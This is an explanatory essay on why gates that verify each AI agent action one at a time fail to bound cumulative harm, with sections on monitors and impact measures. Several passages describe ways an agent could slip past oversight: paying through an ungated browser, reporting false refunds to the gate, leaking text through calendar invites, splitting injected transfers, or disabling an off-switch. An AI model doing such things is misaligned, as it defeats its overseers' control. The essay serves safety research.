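# Cumulative risk from sequences of individually verified AI actions

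## What a gate checks, and three ways approved actions add up

An AI agent is a system, today usually a language model with access to software tools, that carries out tasks by taking actions such as paying invoices, editing files, sending email and connecting services. Some actions are harmful, and nobody can yet inspect a model and establish that it will avoid them. One family of safety proposals therefore treats the model as untrusted and puts a program, called a *gate*, between it and its tools. The agent proposes an action and submits evidence that the action is safe, called a *certificate*. The gate checks the certificate and allows the action only if the check succeeds. Ideally, the certificate is a mathematical proof that a machine can check line by line.

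A gate of this kind gives a guarantee about each action, but the people who rely on an agent care about the whole run, which may contain thousands of actions. Even if every action is certified, the run can still use up a budget, leave an organisation unable to function without the agent, or destroy something that nobody can restore.

### Proof-carrying code and its descendants

Gating depends on proof checking being mechanical, even when finding a proof takes a great deal of search. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) estimate that an adequate proof checker needs a few hundred lines of human-written code. People can audit that much code, and they do not have to understand the agent or even the proof.

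The idea dates from 1996, when Necula and Lee's *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking* proposed a way for an operating-system kernel, the part of the system with full control of the machine, to safely run programs from untrusted sources. The kernel publishes a safety policy, for instance which memory a program may read or write. The program's supplier attaches a formal proof that the code obeys it. The kernel validates the proof and then runs the program with no further checks. Necula and Lee called such programs proof-carrying code, and Necula's *Proof-Carrying Code* (1997) described the mechanism for host systems in general.

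Recent work applies the scheme to agents. In *Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI* (Gabbay, 2026), a travel assistant that wants to book a flight would attach a short cryptographic proof that the booking meets an agreed policy. The recipient could check the proof without trusting the assistant or repeating its computation. In *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (Koomullil, 2026), the language model proposes actions, and a small, formally checked runtime makes the final decision on every side effect.

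In *Containment Verification*, Moon and Varshney (2026) prove once that the gate itself can never let a forbidden effect through, rather than requiring a certificate with each action. Their proof assumes the AI may return any action, so it holds whether the model is well-meaning, confused or hostile. They applied the method to PocketFlow, a minimal software framework for agents, with a policy that confines file reading to one workspace folder, restricts tool calls to a fixed list and caps the number of steps.

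Before a program runs, Necula and Lee's proof already covers everything the program can do. An agent usually has no such program to certify, because it picks each action after seeing the result of the last one. The gate therefore certifies actions one at a time. Unlike a proof in proof-carrying code, these certificates don't cover the whole run unless the gate's designer adds that coverage.

### World model, specification, verifier

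Dalrymple and colleagues gave the approach its best-known general form. They group several research programmes under the name "guaranteed safe AI" and identify three parts that all of the programmes need.

The *world model* is a mathematical description of what actions do. It takes a state of the world and an action, and returns a set of probability distributions over the agent's next observation and the world's next state. It returns a set because the designers may not know the correct probabilities, in which case a guarantee should hold for every distribution they cannot rule out. Without a world model, a proof can only cover the agent's outputs, such as whether a message contains a password, and not their consequences, such as whether a payment leaves enough money for wages.

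The *specification* defines which effects are acceptable. Formally, it assigns a number between 0 and 1 to a world model paired with a *policy*, the agent's complete rule for choosing its next action given everything it has done and observed so far. The *verifier* computes or bounds that number. It can produce a proof that failure is impossible relative to the world model, an upper bound on the probability of failure, or an estimate that converges on such a bound as computing time grows. A system qualifies if the result falls in a range that people have declared permissible. Dalrymple and colleagues want society to set the underlying risk criteria, ideally through collective deliberation.

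The specification in this definition applies to a whole policy, so it can include a limit on total spending or any other condition on how a run unfolds. The problem with long sequences therefore comes from gates whose specifications cover only the action under review, not from the three-part framework itself. Such specifications are the easiest to write and check.

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has also funded the framework through a programme called Safeguarded AI, launched under Dalrymple's direction. ARIA (2024) described the programme's goal as a "gatekeeper" AI that would keep other agents within agreed limits in a given application, such as balancing an electricity grid or optimising clinical trials. The original thesis aimed for a consensus that powerful AI should be deployed only through such gatekeepers. ARIA has since revised that thesis, and the programme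 now funds, among other things, an open-source toolkit that fleets of AI agents can use to produce formally verified artifacts.

### A company and its agent

Suppose a company's rules let its agent make any payment up to €500, connect any existing service to another, and delete any copy of data older than 30 days. A gate checks every proposed action against these rules. The certificates are short. For a payment of €480, the certificate is a proof that 480 ≤ 500.

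The company can afford €20,000 in payments. Forty payments of €500 reach that limit, and the 41st brings the total to €20,500, even though its certificate is as valid as the first payment's.

Problems with the connections are harder to notice. A clerk exports working hours from the time-recording service each month and loads them into the payroll service. The agent connects time recording to a spreadsheet, the spreadsheet to payroll, and its own task scheduler to the spreadsheet so that the hours refresh every night. Each connection joins two existing services, so each passes the gate. The clerk stops doing the export because the figures now arrive automatically, and if the company then switches the agent off, nobody gets paid.

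The company backs up its customer records once a quarter and holds four copies, aged 35, 126, 217 and 308 days. The agent deletes them one after another to save storage. Every copy is older than 30 days, but after the fourth deletion no backup exists.

The *state* is everything the gate records about the situation at one moment. Here a useful state would include the total paid so far, the list of connections, and the surviving copies with their dates. The company's gate needs only the list of services and the dates of the copies, and a gate cannot test what it does not record.

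A *trace* is the ordered record of actions and results in one run. *SafetyDrift* (2026) writes it as (*a*₁, *o*₁, *a*₂, *o*₂, …, *a*ₜ, *o*ₜ), where each *a* is an action and each *o* is the resulting observation. The company's rules are conditions on a single *a*, while the harm is a property of the whole trace.

The *horizon* of a guarantee is the number of actions, or the length of time, over which it holds. Under the €500 rule, the company has spent at most 500*n* euros after *n* payments, which stays within the €20,000 budget as long as *n* ≤ 40. The gate therefore protects the budget over a horizon of 40 payments, or one week at eight payments per working day. The 30-day rule likewise guarantees a surviving backup for three deletions. No such count is available for the connections, because the damage depends on which services the agent joins and how the clerk responds.

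Dalrymple and colleagues suggest using horizons deliberately, by deploying a system for a limited period and then shutting it down or moving it to a safe mode unless a fresh verification succeeds. This also makes the proofs easier, because they cover a shorter period. A time limit would help the company only if the renewal check included the money already spent. A check that applied the same €500 rule and restarted the count from zero would permit another €20,000.

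### Bad proofs, bad rules and evasion

Other things can go wrong with a gate, and they call for different repairs.

A bug in the checker might let through a faulty proof, such as one that 5,000 ≤ 500. People build small checkers to make this unlikely, and in the company's case every certificate was correct.

A rule may misdescribe a single action. Perhaps the bank adds a €40 fee that the rule ignores, so that a €500 payment costs €540. The proof is then valid and the action is still wrong; as Gabbay notes, a certificate that an action meets a specification does not show that the specification is the right one. (The world model can be wrong about an action's effects too, and small errors of that kind compound over a long run.)

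*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 38 studies, gives some evidence on how often rules fail to capture the intended meaning. It reports results from a benchmark on which models translate plain descriptions of planning problems into a formal language. GPT-4o produced well-formed output 96.1% of the time and output with the right meaning 24.8% of the time. The best model trained specially for the task reached 34.2%. GPT-4o dates from 2024 and newer models probably do better, but the gap between its two figures is worrying because it means a wrong specification usually looks fine.

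Koomullil tested hand-declared rules in a small file-system sandbox. A gate with formally checked conditions blocked 67% of the unsafe actions that the experimenter injected, while a list of forbidden patterns blocked 28%. Koomullil could see from the log of attacks the gate missed which conditions the rules lacked. Moon and Varshney had language models write the specifications, and one mode of their pipeline left empty a field that a safety condition referred to. The condition was then true of everything, so the proof succeeded, and all three of their quality checks passed.

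An agent may also get around the gate, for example by paying through a browser session that the gate does not control. Moon and Varshney's theorem assumes that every external effect passes through the verified interface. It does not cover direct system calls, operating system bugs or hardware faults, so Moon and Varshney advise also running the agent in a sandbox.

None of this happened at the company. The proofs were sound, the agent went through the gate every time, and a manager shown any one of the 41 payments would have approved it. Under Moon and Varshney's classification, the case would count as a policy that fails to capture what its authors intended. That seems right, but better rules about single actions would not fix the policy, because it lacks a condition on the trace. If the company lowers the cap from €500 to €100, the total goes over budget at the 201st payment instead of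 the 41st.

The problem can also arise without an attacker. *Securing Agentic AI* (Lotfi, Shanto and colleagues, 2026) gives two hypothetical cases. In the first, an agent that schedules traffic on a 5G network gradually lowers the priority of the capacity reserved for public safety. Each change passes its local check, but the network ends up missing its mandated recovery window. In the second, a clinical agent speeds up several hospital discharges. Each is justified, but together they violate the care pathway's aggregate observation window.

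### Where research stood in 2026

In August, Lotfi and colleagues listed moving from local checks to assurance about whole runs as an open challenge. Tool protocols define which actions an agent can take, and standards and regulations define which sequences are acceptable, but the researchers found no deployed mechanism that connects the two.

Dantas and colleagues reach a similar view in their survey of the literature. They conclude that runtime monitoring is the most mature way of enforcing rules on agents, but that its guarantees cover only single steps or short horizons. Existing verified systems handle plans of 5 to 30 actions, too few to cover the company's 41st payment. The survey ranks safety over whole plans among the most pressing open problems. One of the directions they consider promising is verifying the critical parts of a plan and combining the results into a guarantee for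 the rest, but they found no one who had shown this working at scale. Their systematic search ended in May 2026, and a later check found 11 relevant studies it had missed, so the survey is more reliable on the general state of the field than on whether a particular thing has never been done.

*Local Allow, Global Deny* (October 2026) is about permitted actions that together violate a policy. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (November 2026) covers what a human approver needs to see to catch such a sequence.

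The problem is unsolved, but some methods work. Also in October, Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi (2026) proved in *Proof-Carrying Contracts* that a gate can enforce a total budget through any sequence of requests if every payment must come with a proof that it stays within the budget. But someone has to specify the limit first. The company knew its budget was €20,000, but nobody there had thought to require that payroll keep running without the agent.

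## Why approving every action does not approve the sequence

The company's gate checked all 41 payments correctly, but the company still went over budget. A more capable checker with the same information would have done no better.

### The argument

Write *h* for the history of a run so far and *a* for the action the agent now proposes. The gate works from some extract of the two, its *view*, written *v*(*h*, *a*). Under the company's payment rule, the view is the amount of the proposed payment and nothing else. The argument has three premises:

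1. The gate's decision depends only on its view, so equal views get equal decisions.
2. Two different situations can produce equal views: *v*(*h*, *a*) = *v*(*h′*, *a′*).
3. Carrying out *a* after *h* completes some harm, while carrying out *a′* after *h′* is harmless.

The gate must then either allow both requests, which lets the harm happen, or block both, which also stops a harmless action.

Suppose that every step of the harmful run has the same view as some step of a harmless run, possibly a different harmless run each time. A gate that never blocks a harmless run must then allow every step of the harmful one, so it cannot stop that run early. In the company's case, a run with a single €500 payment is harmless, and each of the 41 payments has the same view as that one, so a gate that allows the single payment will allow any number of payments like it.

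The premises don't depend on the quality of the proofs, so better proofs don't help. A gate that decides partly at random doesn't help either. *Safety Does Not Compose* (Wu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) proves that if a monitor's observations have the same distribution in harmful and harmless runs, its detection rate equals its false-alarm rate.

In practice, views are often similar rather than identical, so a judge can do a little better than the argument suggests. *SafetyDrift* tested a language model that judged each step with no memory of the earlier ones. The model caught 52.6% of the runs that ended in a violation and raised an alarm on 38.2% of the safe ones.

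Premise 1 is close to a definition and premise 3 is a fact about the world, so a designer who wants to avoid the conclusion has to make premise 2 false by giving the gate more information. *Access Control By Tracking Shallow Execution History* (Fong, 2004) ranks monitors by how much of the past they can distinguish, from those that keep the full history down to "memoryless" ones, which always answer the same request in the same way. A monitor that treats more histories as the same can enforce fewer policies. If a designer takes a monitor that enforces a policy exactly and merges some of its states, the new monitor still allows everything the policy permits, but it may also allow sequences that the policy forbids.

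### Sums, combinations and order

How much a gate has to remember depends on how the harm builds up.

The payments form a *sum*, in which each action adds to a quantity and the harm comes when the total passes a limit. A gate can enforce that limit only if it keeps a running total. An attacker can deliberately spread harm across actions in this way. AgentDojo, a benchmark that hides malicious instructions in the material an agent reads, includes a banking task in which the agent sends the attacker a batch of transfers, each for a plausible amount. *Owner-Harm* (2026) describes a layered defence whose fixed logical rules could not catch this case, although another layer did.

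In a *combination*, two permissions are harmless separately but harmful together. An employee who can only register new suppliers, or only approve their invoices, can do little damage, but someone with both permissions can invent a supplier and pay it. *Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026) proves that two agents can together reach a forbidden capability that neither can reach alone. The smallest case has three capabilities, with the forbidden one requiring both of the others. A diagram of links from one capability to another cannot represent this joint requirement, so on such a diagram two agents can together reach only what at least one of them can reach alone.

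To block a combination of actions, the gate needs a record of which ones have already happened, but not their order or number. One of Fong's examples is the Chinese Wall policy, which keeps consultants from advising a client when they have inside knowledge of a competitor. A consultant may open either company's files, but after that may not open the other's.

The same actions can be harmless in one order and harmful in another. Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, gives the example of a rule against sending messages after reading a file. An agent that sends its message before reading the file has leaked nothing. *From Thinker to Society* (2026), a survey of agent security, describes a script that deletes the backups before attempting a system update, which leaves nothing to restore if the update fails. Deleting old backups after a successful update would be routine.

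Schneider's rule needs only one bit of memory, to record whether a read has happened, but other rules about order need more. If an agent edits a record, backs it up and then deletes the original, the edit survives in the backup. But if the agent backs up the record before editing it, the deletion destroys the edit. In both runs, the set of past events is {edit, backup} when the agent proposes the deletion, so a gate that stores only this set cannot distinguish the two runs.

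Fong proved that a monitor that records only the set of past actions cannot enforce some policies. His example is a policy over four actions that permits only the sequences *abcd* and *badc*, along with their beginnings. After *a* and *b* have happened, the monitor is in the same state whichever came first. It must allow *c* so that *abcd* can continue and *d* so that *badc* can continue, so it also allows *abdc* and *bacd*, which the policy forbids. A set also omits repetitions, so forty identical payments leave the same set as one. Fong's remedy is to label each event with its position in the sequence, so that the set contains the full history.

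### Why a stricter limit per action does not help

Lowering the cap on each action does not fix a memoryless gate, because no positive cap limits the total use of a resource over an unlimited number of actions. If each action can use at most *c*, then *N* actions can use up to *N* × *c*, which exceeds any budget *B* once *N* is larger than *B*/*c*.

Even with a cap of €1, the company would go over budget at the 20,001st payment. A person would probably give up before then, but an agent making one payment per second would reach it in just over five and a half hours.

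If the company knew that a run would never exceed 1,000 payments, a cap of €20 per payment would keep the total within €20,000. But that cap would also block a valid invoice for €480, even if it were the first payment of the year, and enforcing the limit of 1,000 would require a counter. A cap that shrinks as the run goes on also requires one. Caps of €10,000, €5,000, €2,500 and so on never add up to more than €20,000, but a gate can apply the right cap only if it tracks how many payments came before.

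When the risk comes from the combination or order of actions, the designer has no amount to reduce and can only ban one of the actions outright, for example by forbidding all messages or all file reads.

### Judging each step against the last

A gate could instead compare the states before and after each action and block any action that makes things noticeably worse. A thought experiment by the philosopher Warren Quinn shows how this check fails.

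In Quinn's *The puzzle of the self-torturer* (1990), a person wears a device that passes an electric current through the body. Its dial starts at 0 and goes up to 1,000. Once a week she may turn it up by one setting and receive $10,000, but she can never turn it down. She cannot feel the difference between neighbouring settings, so each week she has a good reason to take the money, but the high settings are agonising. After 1,000 turns she has $10 million and would gladly give it all back to return to 0.

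A gate that approves every change too small to matter on its own would approve all 1,000 turns, because it compares each new setting with the previous one, and that baseline gets worse with each turn.

More careful measurement cannot always show where a sequence should stop. The philosophers Frank Arntzenius and David McCarthy imagine letting the self-torturer try the settings in different orders and record how often she calls each one "slightly painful" or "moderately painful". Some neighbouring settings would then show a small difference, which she should weigh against the money. Tenenbaum and Raffman (2012), in *Vague Projects and the Puzzle of the Self-Torturer*, reply with the example of smoking. Suppose each cigarette carries the same small, independent chance of causing cancer. Each choice then offers the same pleasure at the same risk, so no measurement will identify the cigarette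 at which smoking stops being worth the risk. Likewise, when a gate approves actions that each carry the same small risk, measuring each action will not show where the sequence stops being worth the risk.

Tenenbaum and Raffman's own solution is that a pattern of choices can be irrational even though none of the choices in it is, which they call "top-down irrationality". Living without severe pain is an extended project, like writing a book. This project requires the self-torturer to stop somewhere before the pain becomes unacceptable. It permits her to refuse the money at a given turn, but it doesn't single out any turn at which she must. They contrast her with an amnesiac, who forgets each earlier turn and has no reason to expect another. The amnesiac ends up in the same agony, yet each of his choices seems reasonable given what he knows. A gate that doesn't remember the actions it has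 already approved is in a very similar position.

Elson (2016) disagrees in *Tenenbaum and Raffman on Vague Projects, the Self-Torturer, and the Sorites*. Elson thinks the puzzle is a version of the ancient paradox of the heap, in which removing one grain of sand never seems to turn a heap into something else. Removing enough grains plainly does, so the claim that one grain never matters must be false somewhere, even if nobody can say where. Likewise, some turn of the dial is not worth taking. Elson illustrates this with a model in which money adds 5 units of value per setting and the pain at setting *k* subtracts about 1.333*ᵏ* units. The tenth turn then adds about 4.4 units of pain for 5 units of value from money, while the eleventh adds about 5.9 units of pain for the same gain. The self-torturer should therefore stop at setting 10, and by setting 16 she is worse off than when she started.

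On either account, someone has to set a limit on the total and hold the agent to it, so the dispute matters less for a gate. Elson's view fits well when the limit is precise, as with a €20,000 budget, because the 41st payment exceeds the budget and is therefore the wrong one. If the limit is vague, as with how dependent a company can safely become on its agent, the designer has to choose a cutoff within the acceptable range.

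The philosopher Michael Bratman proposed that the self-torturer choose a setting in advance, say 25, and stick to it, because if she goes past it she can expect to go all the way to the end. Tenenbaum and Raffman object that a rational person could go on to 26 and stop there. That seems right about people, but a gate only applies its rule. If that rule allows one more step because one step is negligible, it will also allow the next.

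### Putting the history into the state

A critic can accept all of this and still defend checking actions one at a time. The critic would argue that the company's gate failed because its state left out relevant history, and that if the state included that history, checking the current state and the proposed action would be enough.

For a large class of rules, this is correct. A *safety property* is a rule that some bad thing never happens, where any violation occurs by some finite point in the run. In Fong's construction for enforcing such a rule, the gate's state is the complete list of actions so far, and the gate allows a new action exactly when the extended list still obeys the rule. No two histories produce the same view, so premise 2 fails. The gate blocks every action that would break the rule and no others.

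A much smaller state is usually enough. If *S* is the total paid so far, the company's gate can allow a payment *p* only when *S* + *p* ≤ 20,000. The 40th payment passes, since 19,500 + 500 = 20,000, and the 41st fails. For backups, the gate can allow a deletion only if another copy remains. Both rules still check one action at a time, and the certificates are about as short as before.

In an experiment in *Local Allow, Global Deny*, researchers gave a live agent running Qwen3-30B, an open-weight language model, a calendar task with a limit on how much information it could disclose in total. The agent broke the limit in 22 of 60 runs with no guard, in 20 of 60 with a guard that compared each action with the declared purpose, and in none with a guard that tracked cumulative disclosure. The cumulative guard also blocked none of the 120 harmless control runs. A second model, Gemma-4, never broke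 the limit even without a guard, so checking actions only individually doesn't always lead to harm. SafetyDrift's monitor, which also tracks cumulative state, did far better than the memoryless judge, catching 94.7% of violations with 11.8% false alarms. But that comparison favours the monitor, because the researchers used the same state variables to define a violation.

A gate that checks one action at a time can enforce rules about whole sequences, but not all of them, and not even all safety properties. Schneider points out that a monitor cannot enforce a rule that nobody waits more than a given number of seconds for a resource, because it can stop a program but cannot stop time from passing. The company's gate can likewise refuse a bad payment, but it cannot make wages go out by the 28th. Some rules also compare several runs, so even a complete record of one run cannot show whether they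 were followed.

Where the reply does hold, the gate is hard to build, because its builders must make sure it receives every relevant event under the right description. Schneider's rule against sending after reading works only if "send" covers every way to send a message. An agent that cannot send email might still put text in a calendar invitation or a public file name.

The gate must also count spending by everyone who draws on the same resource. If a bookkeeper pays bills from the same account, *S* is too low. Two agents with separate gates can each stay within €20,000 and together spend €40,000. Even a single gate can fail if two requests arrive at once and it compares both with *S* = 19,500 before updating the total.

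The record must also be accurate. Schneider requires that the monitored program be unable to alter the monitor's state, but an agent could get around that protection if the gate relied on the agent's reports. For example, if the gate subtracted refunds from *S* without verifying them, the agent could make room in the budget by reporting refunds that never arrived.

The record must also last. It is more likely to be lost, for instance when a restart sets *S* back to zero, than to outgrow its storage. Some rules need a store that grows without limit, but Schneider expects practical policies to need only modest amounts of storage, and a running total in euros takes a few digits.

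Finally, somebody has to know what to record. Even if everything is kept, the gate still needs a rule that separates acceptable histories from unacceptable ones. The history may also lack the decisive fact. A complete log of the company's agent would show three new connections and a refresh every night, but not that the clerk had stopped exporting the hours.

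## What accumulates: access, dependence and irreversible change

A running total is enough to limit payments. But reliance on the agent has no obvious unit, so even a manager who had worried about it would not have known what limit to set.

### Resources, access, dependence and lost options

Resources such as money, storage and computing time are the easiest case. They have units, and a total can fall again when a supplier refunds a payment or someone frees disk space. But a running total of payments leaves out commitments. If the agent signs a two-year contract at €300 a month, the first payment adds €300 to the total, but the company owes €7,200. The total also leaves out resources that nobody budgeted for, such as staff time. If the agent sends 200 emails that each take a colleague two minutes to read, they use more than six hours of it.

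Access means what the agent can read and what it can do. A gate can count permissions, but permission to read the payroll matters more than permission to read the canteen menu. Connections also differ in how much access they add. Suppose the company has ten services in two separate groups of five, and data can flow between any two services in the same group. Then 20 pairs of services can exchange data. Another connection inside a group adds no pairs, while a single connection between the groups raises the number to 45. Counting pairs instead of connections would catch that difference. An administrator can reduce access by revoking a permission or cutting a connection, but this does not recall data that has already reached another service.

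Dependence is harder to measure, because it concerns what people could still do without the agent. The company could measure it by switching the agent off for a day and timing how long the staff need to run payroll by hand. Dependence can fall if the clerk practises the old export. It can also rise while the agent only repeats the same approved refresh every night, because the clerk gradually forgets how to do the export. Inspecting each refresh more closely would not help, but the gate could block the refresh of the hours unless someone has run payroll by hand in the past 90 days. Even then, a drill in a quiet week is weak evidence that the staff would cope in a bad one.

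Lost options are things that nobody can do any more, such as restoring a permanently deleted record. A gate can count irreversible actions, and some designs cap them across sessions. The count never falls, but sending a thank-you email adds as much to it as deleting the last backup. It also misses changes that become permanent later. For example, a gate may approve deleting a file because the file can be restored from the recycle bin. If the bin empties itself after 30 days, the deletion becomes permanent without another action for the gate to check.

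### Tracking access and reversibility in real runs

*SafetyDrift*, the March 2026 study whose monitor did much better than a memoryless judge, tracks access and reversibility together. The monitor's state has three parts. Data exposure is the most sensitive material the agent has read so far, rated none, public, internal, sensitive or credentials. Tool power is the strongest kind of tool the agent has used, ranked in ascending order as reading, writing files, running code and using the network. Reversibility is full, partial or none. Twelve rules sort the 60 possible combinations into five risk levels: safe, mild, elevated, critical and violated.

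Suppose an agent reads customer emails and saves an extract to a file. Its exposure is now "sensitive" and the risk is mild. If it then emails the extract to someone, it has taken an irreversible network action after reading sensitive data, which violates the rules.

Exposure and tool power can only rise. Reversibility reflects only the latest action, so it returns to "full" as soon as the agent does something it can undo. The state also records levels rather than quantities, so if the company's agent deleted its four backups, the state after the fourth deletion would be the same as after the first.

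The researchers ran Claude Sonnet on 40 simulated office and technical tasks and collected 357 traces, with an average of 8.3 steps. The violation rate depended heavily on the type of task:

| Type of task | Traces | Violations | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code debugging | 67 | 2 | 3% |
| System administration | 90 | 4 | 4% |
| Data handling | 100 | 80 | 80% |
| Research and communication | 100 | 100 | 100% |

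They used these traces to estimate how likely an agent is to move from one risk level to another in a single step. In communication tasks, an agent at the mild level had an 85% chance of a violation within five steps. In the two technical categories, that chance was below 5% from every level. The monitor looks up this probability after each action and raises an alarm when it passes a threshold. On 72 traces held back for testing, it caught 36 of 38 violations (94.7%), on average 3.7 steps in advance. Showing the memoryless judge the last three actions raised its detection rate only from 52.6% to 57.9%, and its false alarms rose to 47.1%.

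It isn't clear that tracking the state produced this advantage, because the researchers also gave the monitor the task type. A rule that raised an alarm on every communication and data-handling task, without examining any actions, would have caught 180 of the 186 violations in the full set (96.8%) and flagged 20 of the 171 safe runs (11.7%), almost the same as the monitor. Such a rule would be useless in practice because it would stop all of those tasks at the start, but it shows how much of the monitor's score the task type can explain.

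The labels are also coarse because they are based on which tool the agent called, not on what it sent. An email sent after the agent viewed sensitive data counts as a leak even if the agent removed everything confidential. The 100% rate for communication tasks may therefore be too high. All the tools were simulated, and the data come from one model, apart from 19 traces from Claude Haiku that showed similar rates.

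*SafetyDrift* also reports that every agent will eventually commit a violation if it runs unsupervised for long enough. This follows from the model's design, in which the risk level can never fall and always has a fixed, nonzero chance of getting worse. At the critical level, the chance of a violation is 7% per step, so the chance of avoiding one for 100 steps is 0.93¹⁰⁰, or about 0.07%. But under the same twelve rules, an agent without network tools could never commit a violation, however long it ran. *SafetyDrift* treats the probability of a violation within the expected length of a task as the figure that matters.

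### How early monitors notice, and how precisely

If a quantity has no good unit, a designer might ask a language model to read the run so far and judge when the risk has grown too large. Two benchmarks from 2026 test whether models can do this.

*PASTABench* (Sun, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,139 simulated runs that each lead to a hazard. It marks the turn where risk first becomes visible and the turn where continuing would cause irreversible harm. A monitor reads each run turn by turn and should stop it between those two points. The best of 16 models, GPT-4o, stopped inside this window and named the right type of risk in 40.74% of runs. It stopped too early in 31% and too late in 0.7%. Averaged over all the models, 47% of stops came too early.

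Particular words triggered some of these early stops. When Sun and colleagues replaced words such as "transfer", "steam" and "knife" with neutral ones, 115 of Gemini 2.5 Pro's early stops moved into the window. Every run contains a hazard, so the benchmark cannot measure how often a monitor would interrupt harmless work, but the number of early stops suggests that it would do so often.

*HINTBench* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) uses longer runs, averaging 24 steps, in which nobody attacks the agent and any harm comes from its own mistakes. It scores models from 0 to 100, with lower scores for missed cases and false alarms. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 80.34 at telling unsafe runs from safe ones. When models also had to find the risky steps, to within three steps, and name the kind of mistake, the best score in the main comparison was 36.74. Trained people scored 73.20.

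Wang and colleagues also cut off the unsafe runs just after the first risky action, to imitate a monitor that has to decide while the agent is still working. The best score for detecting risk fell to 64.43, and the models mostly erred by classifying unsafe runs as safe.

Models stopped too early on *PASTABench* and were too trusting on *HINTBench*. The most likely reason is that many *PASTABench* runs contain alarming words long before anything goes wrong, while a skipped confirmation in *HINTBench* looks like ordinary office work until its consequences appear. Gradual accumulation is probably closer to the *HINTBench* case. Both benchmarks use recorded runs, and neither tests whether a monitor can prevent harm.

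Special training improves a monitor's final verdict more than its timing. In *TRACES*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a monitor on the internal activations of a separate language model that reads the run. On one set of tool-use runs, one version of the monitor flagged 93.9% of the unsafe runs by the end but only 47.5% before the agent had finished.

### Impact measures: a general unit for lost options

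Researchers in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns to maximise a numerical reward, have looked for a single unit for measuring losses, including those nobody thought to list. Their *impact measures* compare the state of the world with a reference state, called the baseline, and reduce the agent's reward by a penalty proportional to the difference.

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, measure the loss of states that the agent could still bring about. If *x* is the current state, *b* the baseline and *S* the set of all possible states, the penalty is

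*d*(*x*; *b*) = (1/|*S*|) Σₛ max(*R*(*b*; *s*) − *R*(*x*; *s*), 0)

Here *R*(*x*; *s*) measures how easily the agent can get from *x* to *s*. In the simplest version, it is 1 if the agent can certainly get there and 0 if it cannot. The penalty is then the share of all states that the agent could reach from the baseline but can no longer reach.

In the example of the company's backups, each of the four copies either exists or doesn't, which makes 16 states, and nobody can recreate a deleted copy. All 16 states are reachable while all four copies exist. The first deletion leaves 8 reachable, so its penalty is 8/16, or 0.5. The next three deletions, each measured from the state just before it, get penalties of 0.25, 0.125 and 0.0625, so deleting the last copy gets the smallest penalty. Krakovna and colleagues acknowledge that people value some states much more than others and suggest adding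 weights, but to choose the right weights, a designer must already know that the last copy matters.

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, proposed *attainable utility preservation*, which replaces states with goals. The designer picks a set of auxiliary goals, and the penalty for taking action *a* in state *s* is

Σᵢ |*Q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*) − *Q*ᵢ(*s*, ∅)|

where *Q*ᵢ is the best total reward the agent could expect on goal *i* afterwards and ∅ means doing nothing. Turner and colleagues divide the result by the agent's total ability to achieve the goals, so that the penalty becomes a proportion. The goals need not resemble what people want. In small grid worlds, five randomly generated goals were enough to produce cautious behaviour. The measure also penalises gains in ability, because an agent that disables its off-switch gains ability too. It could therefore put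 a price on new access as well as on lost options.

### Which baseline to compare with

The choice of baseline determines whether small changes add up. Measuring change from the starting state, the most obvious baseline, penalises the agent for changes it did not cause. In one of Krakovna and colleagues' simulations, a conveyor belt carried a dish of sushi towards a customer, and agents with this baseline took the dish off the belt so that nobody could eat it.

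Comparing with *inaction from the start*, meaning the world as it would be if the agent had never acted, removes that incentive but creates one to undo what the agent was rewarded for. In a second simulation, the agent earns a reward for taking a vase off a belt before it falls and breaks. Some agents collected the reward and then put the vase back on the belt, because it would have broken if they had never acted.

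Turner and colleagues therefore compare each action with doing nothing at that step. The agent is penalized once for moving the vase and gains nothing by putting it back.

But the baseline for this stepwise comparison moves with each action, as it does for the self-torturer, so the effects of earlier actions aren't counted. Suppose each action removes 1% of the agent's remaining ability to achieve other goals, and a gate blocks any action with a penalty above 2%. Every action passes, and after 100 actions only 37% of the ability is left. If the gate instead compared with inaction from the start, it would block the third action, because the total loss would be 1.99% after two actions and 2.97% after three.

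In the post *Towards a New Impact Measure*, Turner replies that the agent should add up the penalties. Splitting a large change into small steps then never reduces the total penalty. In the example, the hundred penalties sum to 100%, while a single action with the same result would carry a penalty of 63%.

This works only if the agent keeps the total, and Turner describes an early version of the measure that didn't ensure this. An agent that expects a button to bring a large reward might never plan to press it more than five times, because of the penalty. But if the reward keeps failing to appear and the agent forgets past penalties each time it makes a new plan, it will keep pressing indefinitely. Turner's fix is to carry past penalties forward. Because the reward for a whole plan has an upper limit in that version, the agent does better by doing nothing once the sum of the penalties would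 exceed that limit. The formula in *Conservative Agency* has no such limit. It subtracts each penalty only from the reward for that step, so an agent whose reward for each action exceeds the penalty has no reason to stop.

The stepwise comparison also works poorly for delayed effects. Turner and colleagues describe an agent that will be shut down unless it disables its off-switch within two steps. With their settings, staying on forever is worth 250. Doing nothing now is worth 249, because the agent could still disable the switch at the next step. Disabling it immediately therefore incurs a penalty of only 1, whereas a comparison with actual shutdown would give a penalty of 250. The simplest version of their agent failed this test. To address this, they simulate several further steps of inaction after each option and compare the results. Krakovna and colleagues extend the comparison to all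 later steps.

*Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures* (Krakovna, writing as Vika, 2020) showed that this doesn't fully solve the problem. Suppose an agent driving a car accelerates towards a red light where a pedestrian is crossing. It is penalized for the predicted accident when it accelerates. After that, doing nothing means hitting the pedestrian, so running the light adds no penalty and braking might even incur one. Krakovna proposes going back to comparing outcomes with inaction from the start, and changing the task reward so that the agent receives it only while the task remains done. An agent rewarded for as long as the vase is intact has no reason to put it back on the belt.

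This seems the better choice for cumulative harm, provided someone can predict what would have happened without the agent. A simulator can do that for a few minutes in a grid world, but nobody can say with confidence what a company's staff would have done instead over a year.

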